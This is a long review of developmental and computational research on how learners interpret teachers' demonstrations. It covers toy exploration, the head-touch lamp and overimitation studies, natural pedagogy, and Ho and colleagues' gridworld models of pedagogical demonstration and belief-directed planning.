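A teacher may leave something out because she doesn't know it, or because she doesn't think it worth showing. Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues, in *Not by number alone*, model how an observer could take this into account:

P(demonstrations) ∝ exp(α × value to the learner − cost to the teacher)

Here α measures how much the teacher cares about the learner's benefit, and the observer infers it from what she chose to show. Suppose showing a function is worth −1 to the teacher herself and 4 to the learner. A teacher with α = 0 shows it 27% of the time, and one with α = 1 shows it 95% of the time, so leaving it out suggests that she doesn't care much. But if she never knew about the function, she would have left it out whatever her α, and the observer learns nothing about her. For the same reason, the observer learns nothing about the toy from a naive adult's omission.

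Bass and colleagues tested the model on 1,024 adults, who saw a cartoon character discover some or all of a gadget's functions and then show some or all of those to someone else. The gadget could tell the time, report the weather, say "hello" and beep. Participants rated the character's teaching more highly when he showed more functions or more useful ones. They rated the same demonstration lower when he knew more functions. The model's predictions closely matched the average ratings in the 15 conditions (R² = 0.96), with two parameters fitted to the data.

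People only partly excused characters who taught little because they knew little. Among characters who taught everything they knew, those who taught two functions got higher ratings than those who taught one. People excused ignorance more readily after answering questions about what the character knew and intended. When they then rated the character again, one who had known only the one function he taught gained 0.77 points on the seven-point scale, while one who had known all four and taught one lost 0.12. Some learners may therefore judge a teacher by how much she shows unless something makes them consider what she knew.

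### Did the effect hold?

Later experiments have repeatedly found that teaching narrows what children try, but not that it shortens their play. Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*, repeated the first toy experiment with 77 American two-year-olds and a simpler felt toy. Toddlers who were given a lesson spent 66% of their playing time on the function they had seen, compared with 48% after an interrupted lesson and 47% after an apparent accident. The taught toddlers also tried fewer kinds of action than the other groups, including the baseline group.

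Shneidman and colleagues then tested 30 American toddlers and 36 from Yucatec Mayan villages in Mexico, where adults seldom teach young children explicitly. The experimenter either taught the child to make the toy beep or pressed the beeper absently while talking on the phone. The taught children tried fewer kinds of action in both places (2.9 versus 5.5 in the United States, and 4.2 versus 5.4 in the villages). The effect therefore does not require formal schooling. Experience may still contribute, since the older Mayan toddlers spent 85% of their time on the beeper after a lesson and the younger ones 49%. However, only 17 Mayan children were taught.

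The closest recent replication, Zsoldos and Király's *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (2025), tested 148 Hungarian preschoolers with a new toy that had four functions. On average, taught children tried 4.44 kinds of action, compared with 6.16 after an interrupted demonstration. They found 0.72 other functions, compared with 1.34, and both figures were almost exactly the same as in 2011. However, the planned test of functions found, which compared the taught group with the other three experimental groups, gave p = 0.044. This was above the stricter threshold that Zsoldos and Király had set because they were running two tests. The taught children did find significantly fewer functions than a baseline group (p = 0.010). Playing time was about the same in all groups.

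Zsoldos and Király also let some children find a function for themselves. The experimenter then took the toy away and said either "Super! This is how this toy can be played with!" or just "Super". When the children got the toy back, those who had heard the longer comment found 1.09 other functions on average, and the rest found 1.03. This fits the model, because the child had picked the function, so the adult's failure to show others was no longer evidence about the toy.

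The comment may still have had some effect. When Zsoldos and Király pooled the demonstration and discovery groups, children who heard teaching language tried fewer kinds of action on average than those who didn't (5.09 compared with 6.12). The researchers replaced ten children who wouldn't or couldn't find a function, so the discovery groups may have contained keener explorers than the demonstration groups.

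*Flexible Minds in Context*, an undergraduate thesis by Sebree (2026), tested whether an adult can avoid the effect by admitting ignorance. Children watched a video in which an adult said either "This is how my toy works" or "I wonder how this toy works". They then saw pictures of her turning on a light by pressing it or by waving a finger above it. Among the 217 children whose play Sebree analysed, those who heard "I wonder" tried more actions of their own, an average of 0.67 compared with 0.38. The difference was concentrated among children who had seen the surprising wave, and the wording made no significant difference after an ordinary press. The toy had only one light and little else to explore, so a lesson could suppress less exploration than with the four-function toy.

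## The light box and the puzzle box: copying needless actions

The children in the toy experiments drew conclusions from what an adult left out. Adults also do things that seem needless, such as taking an extra step or doing something easy in an awkward way. A literal learner tends to attribute these actions to habit or error, whereas a pedagogic learner suspects that the adult had a reason to show them.

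### A lamp and a forehead

Andrew Meltzoff introduced the best-known test of whether children copy needless actions in 1988. He let 14-month-olds watch an adult bend forward and switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. When the infants got the lamp a week later, two-thirds tried to press it with their heads, while no infant in a control group did.

In 2002, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király repeated the experiment with one change. The adult pretended to be cold and put on a blanket. For 13 infants, she let it hang from her shoulders and laid her free hands on the table, and 69% of these infants later used their heads. For 14 others, she held the blanket closed with both hands, and only 21% did. The researchers proposed that infants expect people to choose the most efficient action available, an explanation known as rational imitation. On this account, an adult who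 uses her head when her hands are free must see some advantage in it. If her hands are occupied, she uses her head because she can't use her hands, and an infant whose own hands are free has a more efficient option.

Király, Csibra and Gergely later criticized this explanation in *Beyond rational imitation*, although two of them had helped to propose it. Every infant in the 2002 experiment also pressed the lamp by hand, usually before trying anything else, and this worked. After that, an infant had little reason to think using the head was more efficient. The three researchers also object that no result could contradict the explanation, because both copying and not copying would count as signs of rationality.

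### What natural pedagogy claims

Their new explanation relies on the theory of natural pedagogy, which Csibra and Gergely set out in *Natural pedagogy* (2009). Many tools and customs are opaque, meaning that someone watching an expert can't tell why each step is there. A child who copied only the steps she understood would miss much of her culture's knowledge. Csibra and Gergely propose that humans evolved a solution in which adults signal that they are about to show something worth knowing and infants are ready from birth to respond.

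In *Pedagogy Week*, an online debate about the theory, Gergely distinguished four proposals: infants notice ostensive cues, presume that what follows is relevant to them, expect the adult to be referring to something, and assume that what they learn is true of that kind of thing in general. Commentators largely accepted the proposals about cues and relevance but questioned the other two.

The evidence that infants notice the cues is strong. Csibra and Gergely cite experiments in which newborns preferred faces that looked straight at them, but only if the faces were upright. Newborns also prefer the sing-song speech that adults use with babies to ordinary speech, even if their parents are deaf. In 2020 the ManyBabies collaboration confirmed the preference for this kind of speech with 2,329 infants in 67 laboratories. But a preference does not show that infants know someone is addressing them.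 The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has argued that general processes of attention and learning could produce the same behaviour without an inborn readiness to be taught.

An experiment with a toy mouse illustrates the presumption of relevance. Toddlers who see an adult make the mouse hop across a table into a house usually just put it in the house. If the adult first tells them that the mouse lives there, they copy the hopping more often. Csibra and Gergely reason that these toddlers already know where the mouse goes, so they take the hopping to be the new information. Their explanation resembles Grice's account of conversation.

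The proposal about reference has faced more challenges. Atsushi Senju and Csibra reported in 2008 that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to a toy only if she had first made eye contact or greeted them in infant-directed speech. Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, suspected that any eye-catching behaviour would have the same effect. They showed 22 six-month-olds videos of a woman who turned to look at one of two toys. Before turning, she looked at the infant, nodded, shivered with her eyes lowered, or did nothing.

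The infants followed her gaze after eye contact (p = 0.022) and after the shiver (p = 0.027), but not when she had done nothing. They had looked at her head for about 1.2 seconds when she did nothing and about 1.5 seconds in each of the other conditions. *Gaze Following Is Not Dependent on Ostensive Cues* (Gredebäck, Astor and Fawcett, 2018) tested the question again, and the replication atlas behind FORRT's *Is ostension any more than attention?* records the result as a successful conceptual replication. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the 2014 experiment, so the replication was not fully independent.

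These results refute the claim that infants follow gaze only after ostensive cues. They leave open whether eye contact does more than attract attention, because gaze following shows only where infants look, not what they conclude.

Experiments on generality come closer to measuring what infants conclude. In one that Csibra and Gergely describe, nine-month-olds saw an adult either reach for an object or address the infant and point to the object. A screen then hid the object for five seconds. After the reach, infants noticed if the object had moved but not if a different one had replaced it, and after the pointing the reverse was true. An object's appearance helps an infant recognise others of its kind, but its location usually doesn't. Greater attention alone would not explain this pattern, because it should have helped infants notice both changes.

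Csibra and Gergely use the same idea to explain an error infants make. An adult repeatedly hides a toy in container A and then, in full view, hides it in container B, but infants keep searching in A. Experimenters usually look at and talk to the infant while hiding the toy, and infants made the error much less often in a version without these cues. The infants may have taken the hiding as a lesson about where such toys belong. If so, they were pedagogic learners watching a literal human, and this led them to search the wrong container.

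### Addressing the infant or ignoring her

If natural pedagogy explains the head touches, infants should copy them selectively only when the adult addresses them. Király and colleagues tested this with 69 infants aged 14 months. In one setting, the adult called the infant by name and made eye contact between head touches. In the other, the infant played on the floor about two metres from the lamp, and the adult walked past without ever looking at or speaking to the infant. The adult sounded a buzzer to get the infant's attention, and a colleague behind a one-way mirror switched on a hidden light when the infant was watching. The infants got the lamp ten minutes later.

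| Infants who tried to use their heads | Adult's hands free | Adult's hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Adult addressed the infant | 11 of 17 (65%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Adult ignored the infant | 5 of 17 (29%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |

Whether the adult's hands were free made a difference when she addressed the infant (p = 0.018) but not when she ignored the infant (p = 0.489), and the interaction was significant (p = 0.012). All the infants used their hands first, which always worked, while only about two-thirds of those who tried their heads lit the lamp that way. On their first attempts with the head, only three of the 28 touched the lamp with their foreheads. The others used their mouths, noses or cheeks, or just leaned close. Király and colleagues conclude that the infants had learned a goal, contact between head and lamp, rather than a particular movement.

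The most important comparison for the theory is between 11 of 17 infants and 5 of 17, when the adult's hands were free. On its own, this difference falls just short of significance (p ≈ 0.08 on a two-sided Fisher test). The infants whom the adult ignored were also further from the lamp during the demonstration, and she was absent when they tried it themselves, so the settings differed in more than communication.

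A second experiment tested whether infants would copy the adult when she was absent. The infants watched an adult with free hands address them and light the lamp with her head, and they tried the lamp a week later. Nine of 13 used their heads when she was present and nine of 18 when only a parent was. The difference was not significant, so the infants weren't copying just to please her. In another condition, the adult addressed the infants as before but stopped two centimetres short of the lamp, so it never lit up. Only one of 14 infants copied her, even though they got the lamp after ten minutes instead of a week. Eye contact and a friendly voice are therefore not enough to get infants to copy an action that has no visible result.

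### The blanket as a distraction

Holding a blanket closed also makes an adult look odd, and Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, proposed that this distracts infants from the head touch. They first reproduced the original result, with 10 of 14 infants using their heads after seeing an adult with free hands and 4 of 14 after seeing one with occupied hands. They then had the adult wrap herself in the blanket five minutes earlier and play with the infant by kicking a ball instead of using her hands. By the time she touched the lamp, the infants were used to the blanket, and 11 of 15 copied the head touch.

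Rational imitation predicts the opposite, because these infants had even more evidence that the adult couldn't use her hands. Beisert and colleagues also tried to distract infants from an adult with free hands by placing two red smiley faces on the table. Eight of 15 infants copied her. This rate did not differ significantly from the rate in either original condition, so the evidence that distraction reduces copying is weaker than the evidence that familiarity restores it.

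Király and colleagues reply that the blanket was just as distracting when the adult ignored the infant, yet it did not reduce copying in that case. This is a fair objection to distraction as a complete explanation, but it doesn't explain why infants who were used to the blanket copied so often. Beisert and colleagues' results count against the idea that infants take the adult's occupied hands into account. However, the adult always addressed the infant, so the experiments did not test whether infants learn more when someone addresses them.

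Markus Paulus and colleagues suggested another explanation, based on how infants move. Infants usually put their hands on the table to steady themselves when they bend forward. If the adult's posture matches this, seeing a head touch activates the infants' own way of doing it, and so they copy it. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) review these experiments in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*. Infants copied often when the adult rested each hand on a ball on the table, and less often when she held her hands in the air, although her hands weren't needed for anything else. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) argue in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that these results have other explanations. Posture also can't explain the results for infants who were used to the blanket, since the adult's hands were under it,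 not on the table.

Heimann and colleagues then ran two experiments with 63 infants, one in a laboratory and one at home or in day care. The adult covered her hands with a blanket for some infants but gave no hint that she was cold. About half of the infants in the laboratory and 42% of those in familiar surroundings copied the head touch, compared with 5% of those who saw no demonstration. Whether her hands were visible made no significant difference. However, the laboratory groups had only 10 and 20 infants. Because the adult did not pretend to be cold, the infants also may not have realised that her hands were occupied. Norbert Zmyj and colleagues had earlier found that 12-month-olds took the adult's constraints into account only when her hands were tied to the table.

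Experiments have therefore firmly established that infants copy a pointless head touch after a delay. Several laboratories have found the effect of occupied hands, but it depends on details of the procedure in ways the original theory does not predict. There is less evidence that being addressed influences copying, because few experiments have varied whether the infant is addressed.

### Puzzle boxes

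Older children copy needless steps even when they can see that the steps do nothing. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten gave chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children a box with a reward inside. A human demonstrator poked a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, and then put the stick through an opening in the front to get the reward. When the box was opaque, chimpanzees and children both copied the whole procedure. When it was transparent, they could see that a barrier stopped the stick from reaching the reward through the top hole. The chimpanzees tended to skip the useless step, but the children kept copying it.

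Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil called this overimitation in 2007. They first trained preschoolers to point out which of an adult's actions were unnecessary, and praised them for getting it right. The same children then copied unnecessary actions on new puzzle boxes, even after being told not to do anything silly. Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on an unfamiliar object as causes of the result. But Király and colleagues point out that four-year-olds did not copy an unnecessary action that violated the contact principle, the assumption that one object has to touch another to move it.

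Some children copy actions that they don't believe cause anything. In a 2012 experiment by Ben Kenward, preschoolers copied a step that they had already discovered to be unnecessary, apparently because they thought of it as a rule. According to the paper's title, they also enforced the rule on someone else. Such rules are common in everyday life. Király and colleagues give the example of children learning to use cutlery even though eating with their hands is easier and they prefer it.

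Children may also copy to get on with the adult. Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank had four-year-olds watch two adults get the same result from an apparatus, one with irrelevant actions and one without. The children copied the irrelevant actions less often when the efficient adult handed them the apparatus than when the inefficient one did. They had seen the same demonstrations either way, so their beliefs about the apparatus can't explain the difference. But some children performed the irrelevant actions even for the efficient adult, and a wish to please that adult doesn't explain this.

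The norm-based explanation is compatible with the pedagogic model. A pedagogic learner looks for the reason behind a step, which could be that the step works or that it is the proper way to behave. In terms of reward functions, a child who learns a rule has inferred that the step is good in itself. The social explanation is a rival to the pedagogic model, because a child who copies to be liked needn't have inferred anything from the demonstration. In 2019, Stefanie Hoehl and colleagues reviewed 54 studies and found that causal reasoning, norms and affiliation all play a part. They concluded that overimitation varies with the task, the actions and the context.

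The debate has since turned to whether children switch between two ways of copying, one for useful skills and one for rituals. Altinok, Tatone and colleagues (2022) argue in *If you presume relevance, you don't need a bifocal lens* that a single presumption of relevance is enough to explain both. On this view, a child tries to work out what the adult wants her to know, which may be a technique or a custom.

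### Teaching in other cultures

Several anthropologists have reported that parents in small-scale societies rarely teach young children. If they are right, natural pedagogy looks less like an evolved human trait. Csibra and Gergely answer that these anthropologists judge teaching by the standard of Western schooling, with its verbal explanations. They cite a study of Kpelle children whose author concluded that parents do not teach directly, but also described demonstrations, training and feedback for children practising difficult skills.

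This defence counts any deliberate demonstration as teaching, which makes it easier to claim that teaching is universal. It leaves open how often infants in such places receive the eye contact and special speech that the theory treats as signals. Evidence about how children respond is more useful here. The Yucatec Mayan toddlers, for example, explored more narrowly after a lesson. Nielsen and Keyan Tomaselli also reported in 2010 that Bushman children in the Kalahari overimitated much as children in an Australian city did. Overimitation is not confined to children from Western cities, but these results don't show that it is inborn, since all the children were old enough to have learned from experience when copying is useful.

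### A teacher, a naive adult and a magnetic block

In 2011, Daphna Buchsbaum and colleagues tested the pedagogic explanation directly by keeping the actions the same and changing only what children believed about the adult. Preschoolers saw an adult perform several sequences of three actions on a toy, some of which made it play music. The pattern of successes suggested that a shorter sequence was enough. When the adult said she didn't know how the toy worked, children were more likely to leave out the needless action. When she presented herself as a teacher, they were more likely to copy all three. The pedagogic explanation predicts this, since a naive adult's extra action is probably just part of trying things out.

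In a 2012 experiment that Ho and colleagues describe in *Communication in Action*, Lucas Butler and Ellen Markman varied the adult's apparent intention instead. An adult was tidying up paperclips and a taped wooden block, which he had earlier called a "blicket". For some children he dropped the block on the paperclips and said "Oops!" For others he placed it there on purpose without engaging the child, and for the rest he said "Look, watch this" before placing it. The paperclips stuck to the block each time. The children then got non-magnetic blickets, so the time they spent trying to pick up paperclips indicated how firmly they believed that blickets in general are magnetic.

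Four-year-olds explored longer and made more attempts when the adult had addressed them. Those who had seen the accident and those who had seen the silent deliberate placement did not detectably differ, so acting on purpose was not enough to make children give the evidence more weight. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the theory of natural pedagogy if infants already expect general lessons from someone who addresses them. But the task may have been harder than those for infants, since the children had to keep trying with blocks that never worked.

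### Two effects in the model

Ho and colleagues explain these findings by comparing a literal and a pedagogic learner who see the same event. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a child thinks there is a 20% chance that blickets are magnetic. Paperclips stick to a magnetic block 80% of the time and, because of the tape, to an ordinary block 20% of the time.

A literal learner thinks the adult only wants to tidy up. Putting the block on the paperclips doesn't help with that, so it must be a mistake, which might happen 5% of the time whether or not the block is magnetic. The mistake itself says nothing about magnetism, and the child learns only from the paperclips:

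P(magnetic) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%

A pedagogic learner thinks the adult may also want to inform her. Such an adult has more reason to put the block on the paperclips if there is something to see. Suppose he does so 60% of the time if the block is magnetic and 20% of the time if it isn't. The child now learns from his choice as well as from the paperclips:

P(magnetic) = (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 75%

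The example shows both effects that Ho and colleagues identify. In deviation attribution, the learner attributes an odd action to a wish to inform rather than to error. The pedagogic learner expects the adult to put the block on the paperclips 28% of the time overall, compared with 5% for the literal learner, so the action is less surprising to the pedagogic learner. In inferential amplification, evidence counts for more when someone has chosen to present it than when the learner sees it by chance, which raises the belief from 50% to 75%. The silent placement and the accident give the same result as each other because the literal learner treats both as noise, the first in the adult's decision and the second in his hand.

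Addressing infants can amplify what they learn from a demonstration only if the demonstration gives them something to learn. Ho and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Mikołaj Hernik and Gergely Csibra, in which infants saw an adult briefly put a banana under an upturned flowerpot. If the banana came out peeled and the adult had addressed the infants, they later looked longer, as if surprised, when the same pot produced an unpeeled banana, and they kept doing so over repeated trials. Without the address, the longer looking faded after the first trials. If the pot had never changed the banana, addressing the infants produced no such expectation. This is consistent with the behavior of the infants who saw the adult's head stop short of the lamp, since they also had no result to learn from.

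For the light box, the model allows three possibilities for the adult's goal: she has none, she wants the lamp on and would normally use her hand, or she specifically wants to light it with her head. If her hands are free, using her head is slight evidence for the last possibility, and addressing the infant strengthens that evidence. If her hands are occupied, she has no other way to light the lamp, so using her head shows only that she wants it lit. Addressing the infant strengthens that conclusion, and an infant who wants the lamp lit will use her own hand. The model therefore predicts that being addressed will increase head touches when the adult's hands are free and reduce them when her hands are occupied. Király and colleagues found this pattern, although the reduction, from 8 of 18 infants to 4 of 17, could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.29).

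The model reproduces the pattern of the findings but not the exact rates. Ho and colleagues built it for findings that already existed and chose its settings themselves, although they report that the patterns held across a range of settings. The dispute about the blanket also affects the model. As it stands, it predicts that infants will seldom copy an adult who has been unable to use her hands for five minutes, because her actions give no evidence that the head is the right way to light the lamp, but 73% of infants copied her in Beisert and colleagues' experiment.

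## Coloured tiles: showing a task and doing it

In the experiments with toys and lamps, researchers decided what the adult would do and studied how children responded. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues studied the adults instead, letting them choose their own paths in a simple computer game. Some people just played ("doing"), while others played so that a partner could learn from them ("showing"). The game was a gridworld, a board of tiles on which the player moves one tile at a time. A computer can calculate the value of every move on such a board, so the researchers could compare people's paths with the predictions of a literal and a pedagogic model.

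### A teacher built on a planner

The model starts with a literal demonstrator who knows the reward function R and chooses each step by the noisily rational formula. The probability of her whole path j is:

P_doing(j | R) = P(step 1 | R) × P(step 2 | R) × …

A literal learner watches the path and uses Bayes' rule to work backwards:

P_observing(R | j) ∝ P_doing(j | R) × P(R)

A pedagogic demonstrator thinks ahead to what this learner will conclude and favours paths that lead him to the truth:

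P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α

The last equation is pedagogical sampling, with paths instead of the rectangle game's marked points. The exponent α has the same role as before, but the model stops after one round of reasoning.

Unlike a marked point, which either fits a rectangle or doesn't, a path has no fixed meaning, so the model uses the planner to interpret it. A path is evidence for a reward function if someone with that reward function would be likely to take it. Because a player could walk in circles forever, the model considers only paths up to a maximum length. It also leaves out paths that a literal demonstrator would almost never take.

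### Two equally short routes

A reviewer asked Ho and colleagues whether they could derive the model's predictions mathematically. The published supplement does this for a board three tiles wide and two tall. The demonstrator starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the goal is either X in the top left or Y in the top right. She can reach X by an outer route (left, then up) or an inner route (up, then left). Both take two steps and incur no penalty, so someone who only wants to reach X has no reason to prefer either.

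The outer route is stronger evidence that she wants X, because she is less likely to take it by mistake. If her goal is Y, going up is a good first step, and one mistake after that puts her on X by the inner route. To reach X by the outer route, she would have to make two mistakes, first stepping away from Y and then going up instead of turning back.

Suppose that when X is the goal, she takes each route to X 45% of the time and ends up at Y by mistake 8% of the time by its inner route and 2% by its outer route. When Y is the goal, the percentages are reversed. A learner who starts with even odds will conclude:

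P(X | outer route) = 45 / (45 + 2) ≈ 96%

P(X | inner route) = 45 / (45 + 8) ≈ 85%

At α = 1, a teacher who wants to show X takes the outer route 48% of the time and the inner route 42%. At α = 5 the figures are 65% and 35%, and at α = 20 they are 92% and 8%. The proof doesn't depend on these numbers, because it holds whenever the demonstrator follows the noisily rational formula, or usually takes the best step and sometimes picks one at random.

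The first experiment tested this prediction with 59 people on a larger board with three possible goals. Each goal came up three times, and the researchers told every player where it was. People who were showing took the route that best distinguished their goal an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people who were doing. The model predicted this difference for two of the goals but not for the third. It doesn't explain why some people swerved on the way to the third goal.

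Another reviewer asked whether the clearer routes helped anyone to learn. The first experiment tested only the demonstrators, so it can't show whether they did, but Ho and colleagues later collected judgments from observers for their second task.

### Safe and costly colours

In the second task, a yellow goal was worth 10 points and ended the round, and white tiles were worth nothing. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives eight possible reward functions. The 58 participants first practised working out which colours were safe and using this on new boards. They then played one round with each reward function, and the researchers told them each time which colours were safe.

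Half of the participants played only for points, which were worth two cents each. The other half were also told that a partner would see their moves but not their points, and would then play on a different board. The partner's winnings would be added to their own bonus. Ho and colleagues explain in *Communication in Action* that the different board matters because a partner on the same board could just copy a demonstrator who played well, whereas on a new board the partner needs to know what the colours mean.

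Suppose orange and cyan are both safe. An efficient path to the goal might cross only orange tiles, which would tell the partner little about cyan. A pedagogic demonstrator has a reason to step on both colours, and perhaps to step on them more than once so that it doesn't look like an accident. People who were showing did so:

| Average | Showing | Doing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of colours visited (entropy) | 0.50 | 0.39 |
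| Share of steps on coloured tiles, after reaching the first one | 87% | 82% |
| Returns to a tile already visited | 1.38 | 0.10 |

The entropy is 0 if all the coloured tiles a player visits are the same colour, and rises as the mix becomes more even. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). The two groups won about the same number of points (p = 0.80). A reviewer pointed out that longer paths over safe tiles are not worse in this game, since steps don't lose points. Teaching therefore took the demonstrators some time but lost them few points, and the experiment doesn't show how much they would have given up to teach.

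Another reviewer objected that players who wander about and double back may just be playing more randomly. To test this, Ho and colleagues fitted both models to both groups and let the literal model's temperature rise to whatever value fit best. The pedagogic model still described the showing group better than the literal model did, and the literal model described the doing group better. The best value of α for the showing group was 1 for five of the eight reward functions, the same value that Shafto and colleagues used in the rectangle game. For the other three it was 5, 10 and 20, so it's unclear from the data how determined these teachers were.

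The researchers also gave the paths to an existing IRL algorithm, maximum-likelihood IRL. This algorithm is a literal learner, with no model of teaching, and it adjusts a numerical weight for each colour until the observed path becomes as likely as possible. Overall, it recovered the true reward function better from showing than from doing, whether the paths came from people or from the models. The evidence was a set of maps of the learned rewards. A reviewer suggested that it would be clearer to measure how many points an agent could win using those rewards.

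### Planning for what the observer will believe

The 2016 model scores a path only by what it teaches. It doesn't take into account what the path costs, and one reviewer was dissatisfied that the submitted version needed an added preference for short paths to match the data. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, replaced it with a demonstrator who plans for both aims at once. For each step, she receives:

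R(step) + κ × (observer's belief in the truth after the step − belief before it)

The first term is the ordinary reward. The second rewards her for any increase in a literal learner's belief in the true reward function, and penalises her for any decrease. The weight κ measures how much she cares about teaching, and at κ = 0 she is a literal human. In 2021, Ho and colleagues named this approach belief-directed planning. They point out that the second term could represent other aims, such as hiding one's intentions.

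To plan with this reward, the pedagogic demonstrator has to track both her position on the board and the observer's current belief. This explains why she might walk in a loop. The observer learns something from the loop, so when she returns to a tile, her best next step may be different. A literal demonstrator who returns to a tile faces the same decision as before, with the same probabilities.

Suppose the observer starts with even odds that orange is safe, and each visit to an orange tile is a choice between orange and an equally convenient white tile. At a temperature of 1, a literal demonstrator chooses orange half the time if it is safe and 12% of the time if it loses her 2 points. The first visit therefore raises the observer's belief that orange is safe from 50% to 81%, the second to 95% and the third to 99%. In their 2021 simulations of this task, Ho and colleagues set κ to 10 and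 reduced the value of future rewards by 5% per step. With these settings, the three visits are worth about 3.1, 1.4 and 0.4 points to the demonstrator. If she is next to the goal, a two-step loop delays her 10 points and so reduces their value by about 1 point. She will therefore go back to orange once and then finish.

The older model could also produce loops, but it had to list complete paths in advance and could not weigh a loop's benefit against the delay it causes. The new model handles moves with uncertain results too, where the demonstrator cannot choose a complete path beforehand.

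Ho and colleagues tested the new model on the paths from the coloured-tile experiment. Adding the observer's beliefs significantly improved the fit for seven of the eight reward functions in the showing group, but for only one in the doing group. When they fitted the model to individual players for the 2021 paper, it again improved on the literal model for the showing group (p < 10⁻³⁹) but not for the doing group (p = 0.15). The average estimate of κ was 5.3 for showing and 2.6 for doing.

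The fits also suggest that demonstrators expected observers to be cautious. The players' choices corresponded to low temperatures, averaging 0.22 for showing and 0.15 for doing. But the best-fitting model had them planning for an observer who thought their temperature was much higher, 1.6 for showing and 2.2 for doing. Demonstrators who expect to be suspected of carelessness have more reason to repeat themselves.

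Other researchers have used the same idea for machines. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) builds on a framework by Miura and Zilberstein in which an agent's reward can depend on what an observer believes about it. Miura and Zilberstein used the framework to describe behaviour that makes an agent's goal clear or its next moves predictable. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) applies the idea to animation by choosing characters' movements according to what viewers will infer, for example that one character is helping another.

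### What observers learned from the paths

The 2018 paper also tested human observers. The coloured-tile experiment had produced 464 demonstrations, eight from each of the 58 players. Each new participant watched one demonstration and judged whether each of the three colours was safe or dangerous, winning or losing five cents per answer. Some participants read that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe. The others read nothing about the partner's intentions. The researchers assigned two people to each combination of demonstration and instruction, so each instruction was paired with both kinds of path.

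This design covers all four pairings of human and learner. People who expected teaching but saw a doing path were like a pedagogic learner watching a literal human, the pairing that led to false certainty in the lawn example.

The demonstrator's behaviour affected accuracy more than the observer's beliefs about her intentions did. Showing paths multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by 1.5 (p < 0.001), and the instruction to expect teaching multiplied them by 1.14 (p < 0.05). An observer who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would be right 82% of the time with showing paths and 77% with the instruction. Showing paths also raised confidence by 3.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the instruction raised it by 3.6.

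The instruction's effect did not depend significantly on which kind of path people saw (p = 0.52 for the interaction). The estimates in Ho and colleagues' 2021 analysis imply that the instruction multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.19 for showing paths and 1.09 for doing paths, so people who wrongly expected teaching did no worse on average. The second figure is uncertain enough that the instruction could have reduced their odds by about 10%, but there is no sign of serious harm.

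This seems to conflict with the widget experiment, in which people who thought a teacher had chosen random cards drew conclusions that were too narrow. One possible reason is that the instruction, a single sentence, was weak. Participants who didn't read it still knew they were watching a partner's demonstration, so some may have expected teaching anyway. Those who did read it may also have trusted the demonstrator only a little more, whereas a pedagogic learner in the model relies completely on its account of how she teaches.

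The model's settings suggest another reason. In the 2018 simulations, the pedagogic learner also did better on average than the literal learner. But the simulated literal demonstrator had a temperature of 0.08, while the literal learner assumed a temperature of 3. Given a choice between a tile worth 0 points and one worth −2, this demonstrator would take the first virtually every time, but the learner would expect her to do so only 66% of the time. A learner who underestimates the demonstrator this much draws conclusions that are too weak. Assuming that she is teaching strengthens them, which can help even when she isn't. If people likewise underestimated how carefully the players chose, expecting teaching could have offset this error. Milli and Dragan later used the same human demonstrations to test robots, whose designers have to set these assumptions explicitly.

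### Jumping over red tiles

In the coloured-tile game, demonstrators could teach without losing points. Ho and colleagues (2021) designed another game in which the best way to teach could lose them points, and in which the observer had to learn how something worked instead of what it was worth. Players started at the bottom of a board and had to reach a goal worth 50 points. They lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile. Stepping off a green "jumper" tile could carry the player two tiles instead of one, over the tile in between. The jumpers did this three-quarters of the time in rounds where they were strong and a quarter of the time in rounds where they were weak.

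Eighty online workers first practised finding out which kind of jumper they had. The 39 in the doing group then played 16 rounds, knowing each time whether the jumpers were strong or weak. The 41 in the showing group had the same information, but also knew that a partner would watch them and have to say which kind of jumper they had. They would win 50 points if the partner was right and lose 50 if not.

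A demonstrator can show that the jumpers are strong by using them repeatedly in safe places, so that the observer sees how often they work. She can also try to jump over a red tile. If the jumpers are strong, she loses an average of 2.5 points per attempt, because she lands on red a quarter of the time. If they are weak, she loses an average of 7.5 points. An observer who understands this will take the attempt as evidence that she knows they are strong, whether or not it succeeds.

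To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a player tries such a jump 60% of the time when the jumpers are strong and 10% of the time when they are weak. An observer who starts with even odds would reach these beliefs that they are strong:

| What the observer considers | Jump succeeds | Jump fails |
|---|---|---|
| Only the result | 75% | 25% |
| The result and the decision to jump | 95% | 67% |

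A failed jump is evidence against strong jumpers if the observer considers only the result, but it can still be evidence for them if the observer also thinks about why the player jumped. A demonstrator should therefore take extra risks only if she expects the observer to reason about her intentions.

Ho and colleagues simulated demonstrators teaching each kind of observer. Both kinds of demonstrator jumped more often than a literal demonstrator, but only those teaching an observer who reasons about intentions took more risky jumps. People in the showing group did both. They made about 0.7 more jumps per round than the doing group (p < 0.0001), and the odds that any given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high (p < 0.0001). They apparently relied on their partners to understand what they were trying to do, not just to count how often the jumpers worked.

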